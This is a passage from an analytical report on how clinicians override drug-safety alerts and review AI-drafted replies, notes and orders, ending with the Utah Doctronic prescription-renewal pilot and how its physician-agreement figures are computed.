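Inappropriate overrides are associated with more harm than appropriate ones. In one intensive care study that Poly and colleagues cite, there were 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient was at risk.

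### False alarms or habit

Checking a patient's medication history takes less work than asking a panel of reviewers whether an allergy alert is relevant. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers received in 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy.

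Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts, presuming the patients tolerated the drug. That presumption is a reasonable starting point, but a record that a nurse gave a dose doesn't show that the patient had no reaction to it.

The false alarms also don't explain why prescribers overrode the other alerts. If prescribers were picking out the false alarms, they should have overridden noticeably fewer alerts for patients with no record of having received the drug, but they overrode 98.8% of those alerts and 98.9% of the rest. They overrode 98.5% of alerts even for potentially life-threatening reactions. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may be overriding alerts by habit, which they call "automatism". Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate a false alarm and select a meaningless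 reason, such as the default option. Prescribers may therefore have been right most of the time without assessing most of the alerts.

### Overload and habituation

A case report in *Pediatrics*, summarized in Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate*, describes how alert fatigue can harm a patient. Staff treating a two-year-old boy with a recorded sulfonamide allergy overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him alternative drugs. They then overlooked a new allergy alert, and he continued to receive a drug that was wrong for him. The confusion contributed to his decline, and he later died.

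Alert fatigue of this kind has two possible explanations, overload and habituation. With overload, clinicians receive more alerts than they can carefully consider, so they miss useful ones among the useless. With habituation, an alert loses its effect because the clinician has seen it many times, even if there are few others. A hospital would address overload by removing uninformative alerts, and habituation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

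*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The data covered three and a half years and included 326,203 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, as would be expected if overload is the cause. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw. These are comparisons between clinicians, so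 other differences between them could explain the results.

If habituation is the cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and less often as the months pass. Only six new reminders had enough data to test this, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. It probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season.

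The test was weak. It covered only six reminders, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become used to reminders in general before these six appeared. By contrast, an earlier randomized study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The New York drug alerts couldn't show whether a similar decline occurred, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

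The finding about repeats also has more than one possible explanation. Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a source of overload because repeats are less likely to contain new information, but habituated clinicians would ignore repeats as well. Clinicians may also have already made up their minds. After overriding a drug alert once, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. In Boston, doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time allergy alerts and 89.7% of repeated ones, perhaps because they already knew that the patient tolerated the drug. The evidence so far favors overload, but no one has tested habituation fairly with drug alerts.

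Asking clinicians whether they feel fatigued may not reveal whether they still rely on alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff had stopped relying on them.

### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

If useless alerts distract clinicians from useful ones, removing them should improve responses to the rest. At a pediatric hospital whose results Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. But the rate could fall this much even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. For example, if pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500,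 or 86%.

A better test is whether patients receive fewer dangerous combinations of drugs. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only of high-risk interactions. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new system, after adjustment for differences between patients and units (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effects of narrowing existing alerts and introducing well-chosen ones.

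Broad interaction alerts did worse in Australia. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues compared two hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced them without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 charts from before and after the change. The alerts had no significant effect on clinically relevant interactions or on harm. Only 0.5% of the 37,229 potential interactions in the charts harmed a patient, so if a system had warned of every one, nearly all its warnings would have been about interactions that did no harm.

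The wider literature is more positive, but much of it is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts, including 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which did not account for seasonal changes.

Making an alert harder to override can also interfere with needed treatment. In one trial that Bell and colleagues include, a near "hard stop" alert all but prevented doctors from prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the Bactrim example. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it or led doctors to stop warfarin inadvertently.

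Some developers now use AI to decide which alerts to show. According to the review *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, some of these projects train models to predict how physicians will respond to an alert. This approach treats past overrides as correct. A model trained on the Birmingham log would learn to suppress nearly every allergy alert, including any that prescribers should have followed.

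### Orders that disappear and come back

The logs can also record the clinician's decision incorrectly. At Samsung Medical Center, the log recorded doctors as having followed an alert if they removed the order after seeing it. Park and colleagues counted an override if the patient received the same prescription within 48 hours. Of the 182 alerts in their sample that were logged as followed, the reviewers counted at least 155 as overrides.

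The override rate was 61.9% in an earlier study at the same hospital that used only the log, compared with 92.9% in the newer study. The re-orders explain only part of this gap, because the hospital had also changed its drug database and Park and colleagues had selected alerts that doctors often override.

Clinicians also abandon orders when they see no alert. *Abandoned Inpatient Orders* (2026) covers 6.8 million medication orders at two large US health systems. It used silent alerts, which record an event without showing the clinician anything, to find orders that were started but not signed within 24 hours. Clinicians abandoned 11.2% of orders at the first system and 25.0% at the second. The two rates aren't comparable, because the first system tracked all inpatient medication orders and the second tracked only certain drugs.

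Clinicians reordered 65.3% of the abandoned orders within 24 hours at the first site and 54.2% at the second, so an abandoned order is not necessarily a change of mind. Clinicians abandoned about 4% of all orders at the first site and 11% at the second without reordering them within that time. The study suggests that many clinicians had been interrupted or had changed how they were entering the order. Consistent with this, abandonment was more common among clinicians ordering for more patients, and the most senior doctors had the lowest rates.

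Voiding an order is more deliberate than abandoning one. *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* treats voided orders as mistakes that clinicians caught themselves. Only 0.5% of the 5.8 million orders were voided. A hospital that counted every abandoned order as a caught error would probably overstate how often clinicians catch their own mistakes.

### What carries over to AI drafts

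The same problem could inflate the rejection rate for AI-drafted orders. A doctor called away from a list of drafts may leave one unsigned and enter the same order by hand an hour later. To distinguish this from a real rejection, the hospital would have to search for a matching order for the same patient over the next day or two. If doctors had to type a justification for each draft they approved, many would probably soon enter meaningless text, as has happened with the reason fields in drug-safety alerts.

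Override rates for drug-safety alerts can't be applied directly to AI-drafted orders. A doctor who overrides 95% of alerts has learned that most of them are useless, so that rate is weak evidence of how the same doctor would treat a draft that is usually right and saves work.

An alert also describes the hazard, so when the doctors in Seoul overrode 15 of 28 relevant alerts, they had a warning about the problem on the screen. A draft with the wrong dose contains no such warning, which should make the error harder to catch. But a doctor who hasn't seen thousands of false alarms may also read more carefully. Alert logs can't show which effect is larger.

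The main remedy for alert fatigue, deleting irrelevant alerts, is of little use for drafts. A hospital loses nothing by deleting those alerts, but sound drafts are the reason for having the assistant. The equivalent step would be to stop having doctors review the drafts least likely to be wrong, so the software would issue those orders without a clinician's signature.

Renewals are the drafts most like repeated alerts, because the same drug comes up for the same patient several times a year. A doctor who has approved a renewal once has a good reason to approve it again. But as with a repeated alert, the doctor may respond as before when something important has changed, such as the patient's kidney function.

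## Acceptance and editing of AI drafts in routine care

Since 2023, several hospitals have published records of what clinicians do with AI drafts in daily work. Most drafts are replies to patients' messages or visit notes, and very few are orders. The drafts closest to orders come from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic where an AI system recommends prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals before the doctor meets the patient.

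### Recommendations in a virtual clinic

Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat in the clinic's app, which takes around five minutes. The system, built by K Health, combines the answers with the patient's health record, ranks the possible diagnoses and recommends what to do. A physician then sees the patient by video and enters the orders in the record.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared an AI system's recommendations with the physicians' final decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. In 262 visits (56.8%), the two were concordant, meaning they agreed on everything, including the type of diagnosis, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and any referral.

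Physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and the researchers did not know how many did. The 56.8% therefore measures how often physicians and the computer program agreed, not how often physicians accepted its recommendations. Physicians may have reached some or all of the matching plans without seeing the recommendations.

Concordance also depends on how strictly researchers define a match. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians had access to an AI's list of possible diagnoses. The clinician's diagnosis was on the list in 84.2% of visits and at the top in 60.9%.

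At Cedars-Sinai, four experienced physicians rated the AI's recommendations and the treating physicians' decisions in all 199 visits where the two disagreed and a random 85 of the others. They preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the treating physician's decision in 11.3%, and rated the rest as equal. The gap was widest for urinary symptoms, where they preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the physician in 9.2%. The treating physicians' most common fault was leaving out a useful test, such as a urine culture for a recurrent infection, or starting treatment without one. They did better than the AI when the patient's story changed between the chat and the video call, or when they could see the problem, such as bleeding on the surface of the eye.

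Unlike the acceptance figures in most studies, these ratings allow a rough comparison between physicians' actual decisions and the result of accepting every AI recommendation. The raters judged the AI's recommendation inadequate or potentially harmful in about 14% of visits. The physician's decision was acceptable in roughly 60% of those visits, but any physician who never scrolled down to the recommendation made that decision without it, so the 60% can't be treated as the rate at which physicians caught AI errors. In another 15% of all visits, the AI's recommendation was acceptable and the physician's decision was not. On these ratings, physicians made poor decisions in 21% of visits, and would have done so in 14% if they had accepted every recommendation.

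The comparison probably overstates the AI's performance. The raters knew which decisions were the AI's, and K Health paid for the study and had its employees do some of the rating. The sample also leaves out 133 visits in which the system withheld its recommendations because it was unsure whether the patient needed to go to an emergency department. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a doctor who departs from a draft is correcting an error.

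### Radiotherapy plans in 2021

An older study with an unusual and still useful design followed doctors from a simulated choice to a real one. It predates today's AI assistants and concerns radiotherapy plans, which specify how to direct radiation at a tumour, so its percentages are not a guide to current products.

*Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. For each patient with prostate cancer, an oncologist compared a radiation plan made by an algorithm with one made by a human specialist. The algorithm based each plan on the most similar of 99 patients the hospital had already treated, according to the hospital network's own account, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (UHN, 2021). The first phase used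 50 patients who had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect their care. In the second phase, another 50 patients who were about to start treatment received the plan the oncologist chose.

Oncologists considered 92% of the algorithm's plans acceptable in the simulation and 86% in real use, which McIntosh and colleagues describe as stable. But the share of cases in which the oncologists chose the algorithm's plan over the human one fell from 83% to 61%. They didn't know which plan was which, so distrust of machines probably doesn't explain the drop. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, suggested in UHN's account that doctors may judge differently when they feel that a patient's care is at stake. The two phases also involved different patients, which may explain some of the drop.

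The gap between 86% and 61% in the second phase arises because an oncologist can find a plan acceptable and still prefer another. A doctor who reviews a drafted order sees only one version, so the acceptance rate for orders mostly measures whether the draft was good enough to sign. Doctors may accept some drafts that they would have passed over if they had seen a better alternative.

### Orders drafted from recorded visits

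No vendor or hospital appears to have published an acceptance rate for orders drafted from recorded visits, and the available statements are informal. At Stanford Health Care, 48% of clinicians had adopted AI scribes, which draft visit notes from a recording, when project leader Isil Arican spoke to the trade press. Arican called the scribes a success but said that more advanced features, such as drafted orders, were "not yet delivering consistent value", according to *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way* in Becker's Hospital Review.

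Providence, a group of 51 hospitals, has reported a much more favourable figure. Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade* cites a LinkedIn post in which an executive said that staff had accepted 84% of AI drafts across 14 workflows. The figure was 91.8% for one tool, which helps with the approval that insurers require before paying for some prescriptions. Both figures cover only the week immediately after the launch. The article doesn't define acceptance or give the number of drafts, and some of the 14 workflows concern billing, so the 84% can't be used as an acceptance rate for clinical orders.

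When an acceptance rate for orders is published, it will probably be high, because an order drafted from a recording mostly repeats what the doctor has just said. The Cedars-Sinai system, by contrast, makes its own recommendation, which a doctor may well disagree with. Doctors will usually accept an order drafted from a recording even if the software filled in the wrong dose, so a high rate would not show that they review orders well. A single rate would also mix the parts the doctor dictated with the parts the software guessed.

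Visit notes drafted from the same kind of recording give some idea of what clinicians correct. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, of which 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% involved medications. In one example, "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Clinicians also removed drugs that did not belong in the current plan. Only 7.2% of edits swapped everyday words for medical ones or the reverse, and 3.1% changed the politeness or warmth of the text.

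Orders need many of these details, and software that drafts orders from the same conversations could get them wrong in the same way. But the study doesn't provide a modification rate, because Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited. It also can't show how many mistakes the clinicians left in. The category for tests includes corrections to a test's result or timing as well as to the request for it.

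### How often pharmacists change human orders

A high acceptance rate for AI drafts looks less suspicious when compared with the rate for orders that people write. In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues examined 13,404 hospital orders that pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic reviewed over several days in April 2022. The pharmacists passed 13,133 of them, or 98.0%, with a median review time of 10 seconds.

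The pharmacists found fewer errors than the remaining 271 orders suggest, because that count includes orders the prescriber cancelled before review, duplicates and schedule changes. The researchers also chose ten common drugs with fairly simple rules, such as acetaminophen and the anti-nausea drug ondansetron, so the rate for all drugs could well be lower than 98%.

The study also checked orders against automatic rules for matters such as dose, allergies, laboratory results and interactions, but pharmacists couldn't see the results. They changed or stopped 2.8% of the orders that failed the rules, only twice the 1.4% rate for orders that passed, though the rules were deliberately strict, so most of the orders that failed were probably fine.

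Ojha and colleagues treated the pharmacists' verdict as correct, so no one independently checked the 13,133 orders that the pharmacists passed. The baseline therefore has the same gap as the figures for AI drafts. It does show that reviewers can be expected to pass nearly all routine drug orders, so a 98% acceptance rate for AI-drafted orders of the same kind would be unremarkable.

### Replies to patients

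Hospitals have published far more about drafted replies to patients. Usually, a patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, and the health record shows a draft reply below the message. The clinician clicks one button to start from the draft or another to start from a blank page. Most studies count clicking the first button as "use", which is much weaker evidence of acceptance than signing a draft unchanged.

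The best-known figure for how often clinicians use AI drafts is 20%, from *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The study followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 wrote the drafts. The 20% is the average of the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered three messages counts as much as someone who answered 200. When all the replies are pooled, clinicians used about 14.5% of the available drafts. A quarter of replies had no draft, for example because the message had an attachment or was not in English, so clinicians used drafts for about 11% of all replies.

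The choice of average matters most where clinicians' use rates differ a lot. The individual use rates of Stanford's gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners averaged 24%, but together they used only about 9% of their drafts. Rates also differed by role, averaging 44% for clinical pharmacists in primary care and 15% for the physicians and advanced practitioners there.

Two other American health systems found similarly low use. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports on a study of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health from October 2023 to August 2024. Providers started with the draft in 19.4% of cases in which they saw one, and they tended to choose drafts that were shorter, easier to read and more informative. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin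 and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at UCHealth in Colorado used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. This is a share of all drafts produced, whether or not anyone needed them.

A hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, reported much higher use. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started with the draft in 58% of cases. The clinicians had to complete an online course to get access, so they may have been keener than average.

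Many clinicians who started from a draft then deleted most of it. Only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, had a word match of 10% or more with the draft. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had clicked the wrong button. But the word-match measure may be too strict. On a second measure, replies below the 10% threshold still scored 0.58 for overlap with the draft, compared with 0.16 for replies that clinicians wrote from scratch. The share of replies that used something from the draft therefore lies between 25% and 58%.

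*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies, most of them simulations. At one site with real patients, use of the drafts rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after 17 nurses joined the original group of physicians. Nurses may receive simpler messages, or find the drafts more helpful for the messages they get. The site had earlier rewritten its instructions to the AI, after which clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but did not use them more often.

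At the same site, clinicians used just 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, which is the figure closest to a strict acceptance rate. If that is a share of the same drafts as the 17.5%, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as the AI wrote them. They were plainly not rubber-stamping these replies in bulk, though they could still have missed errors in the parts they kept.

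These older rates may underestimate the use of current models, since the Stanford, UCHealth and Groningen drafts all came from GPT-4. A newer Dartmouth analysis, presented in July 2026, still found frequent mismatches between AI replies and what clinicians write. It compared the two across 146,000 conversations, using drafts from the health system's own portal and from models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The AI's replies were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, or failed to ask a question. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, and the physician replaced this by asking whether she could be pregnant.

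Training the models on individual physicians' writing reduced the estimated amount of editing by 26%. These estimates compare each draft with the clinician's actual reply, so a different but equally good draft would count as needing edits. The researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

### Perceived and measured time savings

Clinicians often feel that drafts save time even when measurements show no saving. At Stanford, clinicians took an average of 260 seconds from opening a message to sending the reply before they had drafts and 268 seconds afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Garcia and colleagues also asked clinicians whether the tool would save time, and later whether it had. On a scale from 1 (strongest agreement) to 5 (weakest), the average answer barely changed, from 2.23 before the pilot to 2.29 after five weeks of use.

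The clinicians may have been noticing reduced effort rather than saved time. Their mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion scores also improved. Correcting a text can be less tiring than composing one, even if it takes as long. This evidence is fairly weak, because only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys and there was no comparison group without the drafts.

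In the Groningen records, clinicians who kept at least 10% of the draft took a typical 74 seconds to write the reply, compared with 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. But they spent longer reading before they began, 53 seconds compared with 34. The total time was about the same, at 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. In a randomized study covered in Hu and colleagues' review, physicians with access to drafts also spent more time reading. They spent the same time replying and sent longer messages.

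At NYU, replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, 7% less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch. According to NYU Tandon, the time providers spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the gain. The two groups also contained different messages, and providers may well have chosen the draft when the question was easy.

At UCHealth, 11 of 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly with the drafts, but only 20 of 43 physicians and advanced practitioners agreed. Only five of those 43 said drafts rarely needed significant edits. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, said colleagues put the time saving at about 25% for shorter messages. In Dartmouth's account, Burdick guessed that a draft would substantially benefit doctors only if they had to edit less than 30% of it.

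AI scribes save a small but measurable amount of time. A study of 8,581 clinicians at five US health systems found 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time (Pennic, 2026, *JAMA Study*). Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* adds that the savings were greatest among clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits. Visit notes are long, so a usable draft of one replaces more typing than a draft of a 50-word reply does.

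Saving time is less clearly good for drafted orders than for drafted messages. Most of the time a draft saves on a message is typing, but an order takes little typing, and much of the work is checking the chart. If a hospital found that its doctors were handling renewals in half the time, it would have to find out whether they were typing less or checking less.

### Why the rates differ so much

Rates for notes drafted by AI scribes can vary widely depending on the denominator. In a network of emergency departments described in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, clinicians began 17,780 recordings, and 13,400 of these (75%) led to a signed AI-drafted note. But AI-drafted notes made up only about 8% of all clinicians' notes, because half of the clinicians never used the tool and the others didn't use it for every patient. In *Ambient AI Scribes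 in Clinical Practice*, a randomized trial of two scribes, clinicians given a scribe used it in only about a third of visits.

The table lists these figures alongside the others. "Used" means that the clinician started from the draft, regardless of how much of it they kept.

| Draft and source | What the study counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care recommendations, Zeltzer and colleagues | Physician's decision matched on every point | 461 visits with a recommendation | 56.8% |
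| Radiotherapy plans, McIntosh and colleagues | Oncologist chose the algorithm's plan over a human one | Comparisons for 50 past patients, then 50 current ones | 83%, then 61% |
| Drug orders written by people, Ojha and colleagues | Pharmacist passed the order | 13,404 orders for ten common drugs | 98.0% |
| Mixed drafts at Providence, Becker's Hospital Review | "Acceptance", not defined | Not stated | 84% |
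| Replies at Stanford, Garcia and colleagues | Used | Replies with a draft available, averaged by clinician | 20% |
| The same replies | Used | 9,621 replies with a draft available | About 14.5% |
| The same replies | Used | All 12,844 replies | About 11% |
| Replies in Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Used | 919 replies | 58% |
| The same replies | Used, with a word match of 10% or more | 919 replies | About 25% |
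| Replies at NYU, NYU Tandon | Used | Cases in which a draft was shown | 19.4% |
| Replies at UCHealth, English and colleagues | Used | 21,323 drafts produced | 12% |
| Replies at one site, Hu and colleagues | Used with little or no editing | Drafts at that site | 2.6% |
| Emergency notes, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* | Recording led to a signed AI-drafted note | 17,780 recordings | 75% |
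| The same departments | Note drafted by AI | 315,242 notes | About 8% |
| Visit notes, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Clinician used the scribe | 24,696 visits with one product, 23,653 with another | 33.5% and 29.5% |

Some low rates include drafts that no one looked at. UCHealth's system wrote a draft for each eligible message, including any that a clinician answered by phone or that needed no answer. Counting those drafts as rejections would make the reviewers seem more critical than they were. At Cedars-Sinai, acceptance could be overstated, because a physician whose decision matched a recommendation they never saw would appear to have accepted it.

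Whether the clinician has to respond to the draft also matters. In these studies, clinicians could write every reply from scratch and ignore the drafts for weeks without falling behind. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists could not ignore an order, because it stayed in their queue until someone dealt with it. Drafted renewals are more like the pharmacists' orders, because a patient is waiting for the drug and the doctor has to approve, change or refuse the request.

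Clinicians would probably accept more drafted orders than drafted replies even if both contained the same share of errors, because orders take more effort to replace. A clinician who dislikes a drafted reply can often write two sentences of their own faster than they can fix the AI's five. To replace a drafted order, they have to find the drug in a catalogue and re-enter the dose, quantity and pharmacy.

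Higher stakes should have the opposite effect, as they seem to have had in Toronto. A wrong dose can do more harm than a clumsy sentence, so doctors might read an order more closely. But anyone who reads a clumsy sentence can see the problem, and the patient will see it under the doctor's name. The heavy editing of replies shows that clinicians change text they don't like, but it is weak evidence that they would look up a patient's kidney function before signing a prescription that looks normal.

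## Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah is letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, at first with a physician approving each one and later with much less review. One of the measures for deciding when to reduce the physicians' role is how often they agree with the AI. Their approvals therefore count as evidence that the AI can work without them, whereas in most clinics a doctor's approval of a drafted renewal is only meant to protect the patient. If physicians in the pilot approve renewals without reading them, they make the AI look ready to work alone.

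The pilot began in December 2025, and Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and some blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

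### The three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the pilot's terms. The agreement is titled a draft, but the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network, and then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and blood tests. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician.

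Physicians' review of these decisions shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Benchmarks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; concordance with physicians; successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
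| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

In phase one, a physician can stop a wrong renewal. In phase two, the physician may not find the error until the patient has started taking the medication. In phase three, physicians do not review 90% to 95% of renewals. Pharmacists can still question any renewal, and the agreement requires Doctronic to tell them which ones come from the AI.

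The concordance rate is the share of cases in which the physician's decision matches the AI's. Doctronic must report it every month, separately for approvals and denials, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum for it or for any other benchmark. The only numerical condition for ending phase one is the number of patients.

Later accounts describe the phases differently. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, not the first 250 patients overall. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but that each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The Becker's report matches the new rule, though the office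 doesn't say when the rule changed.

The new rule is considerably stricter. Spreading 250 patients over 190 drugs gives little more than one patient per drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group could advance.

Accounts of phase two conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. But the agreement requires physicians to review every case, and in April 2026 state officials were still describing a review soon after each prescription. The 10% figure matches the upper end of the range for phase three, so the article probably gives the phase-three figure for phase two. At 10%, 1,000 patients would yield only 100 reviews.

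### Results from the first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget covered in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests instead of renewing them. Physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

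For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician did not approve, second did | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in about 848 of 1,000 cases, or 85%. Counting the second physician's approvals raises this to 89%. Both are lower than the headline figures of 91% and 97%, which cover only the cases in which the AI recommended renewal. Concentrating on those cases is reasonable when assessing safety, because an unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and delays the patient's drug but doesn't give the patient an unsuitable prescription.

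However, the two kinds of disagreement are linked. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious escalations. Unless the AI also gets better at telling suitable renewals from unsuitable ones, lowering its approval threshold will also let more unsuitable ones through. The 91% figure would then apply to a more cautious system than the one patients were using.

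Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are. If there were 250 recommendations to renew, an observed rate of 97% would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 94% to 98.5%.

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which gains the right to operate with less review if they agree with its AI. They held back 9% of renewals at first reading, so they didn't approve everything, but a reviewer can hold back drafts without checking them, as in the invented example of Reviewer B. The physicians may have been conscientious, but the published results don't include how long they spent on each case or how many known errors they caught.

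They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped the drug, and the pharmacy data still showed it as active, the AI and both physicians could make the same mistake. In May, the Utah Department of Commerce considered making access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists improved requirements for health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

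### Rechecking only the disagreements

The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% entirely because a second physician reviewed the cases that the first did not approve. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Renewals that the second physician approves are reclassified as "appropriate", but those that the first approved can't be reclassified because the second physician doesn't see them.

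Suppose two physicians each object to 9% of renewals at random, without reading any of them. About 99% of the renewals will still get approval from at least one physician, which looks like near-perfect agreement with the AI, but only 83% will get approval from both. Requiring both approvals instead of either one therefore lowers the measured agreement by 16 percentage points.

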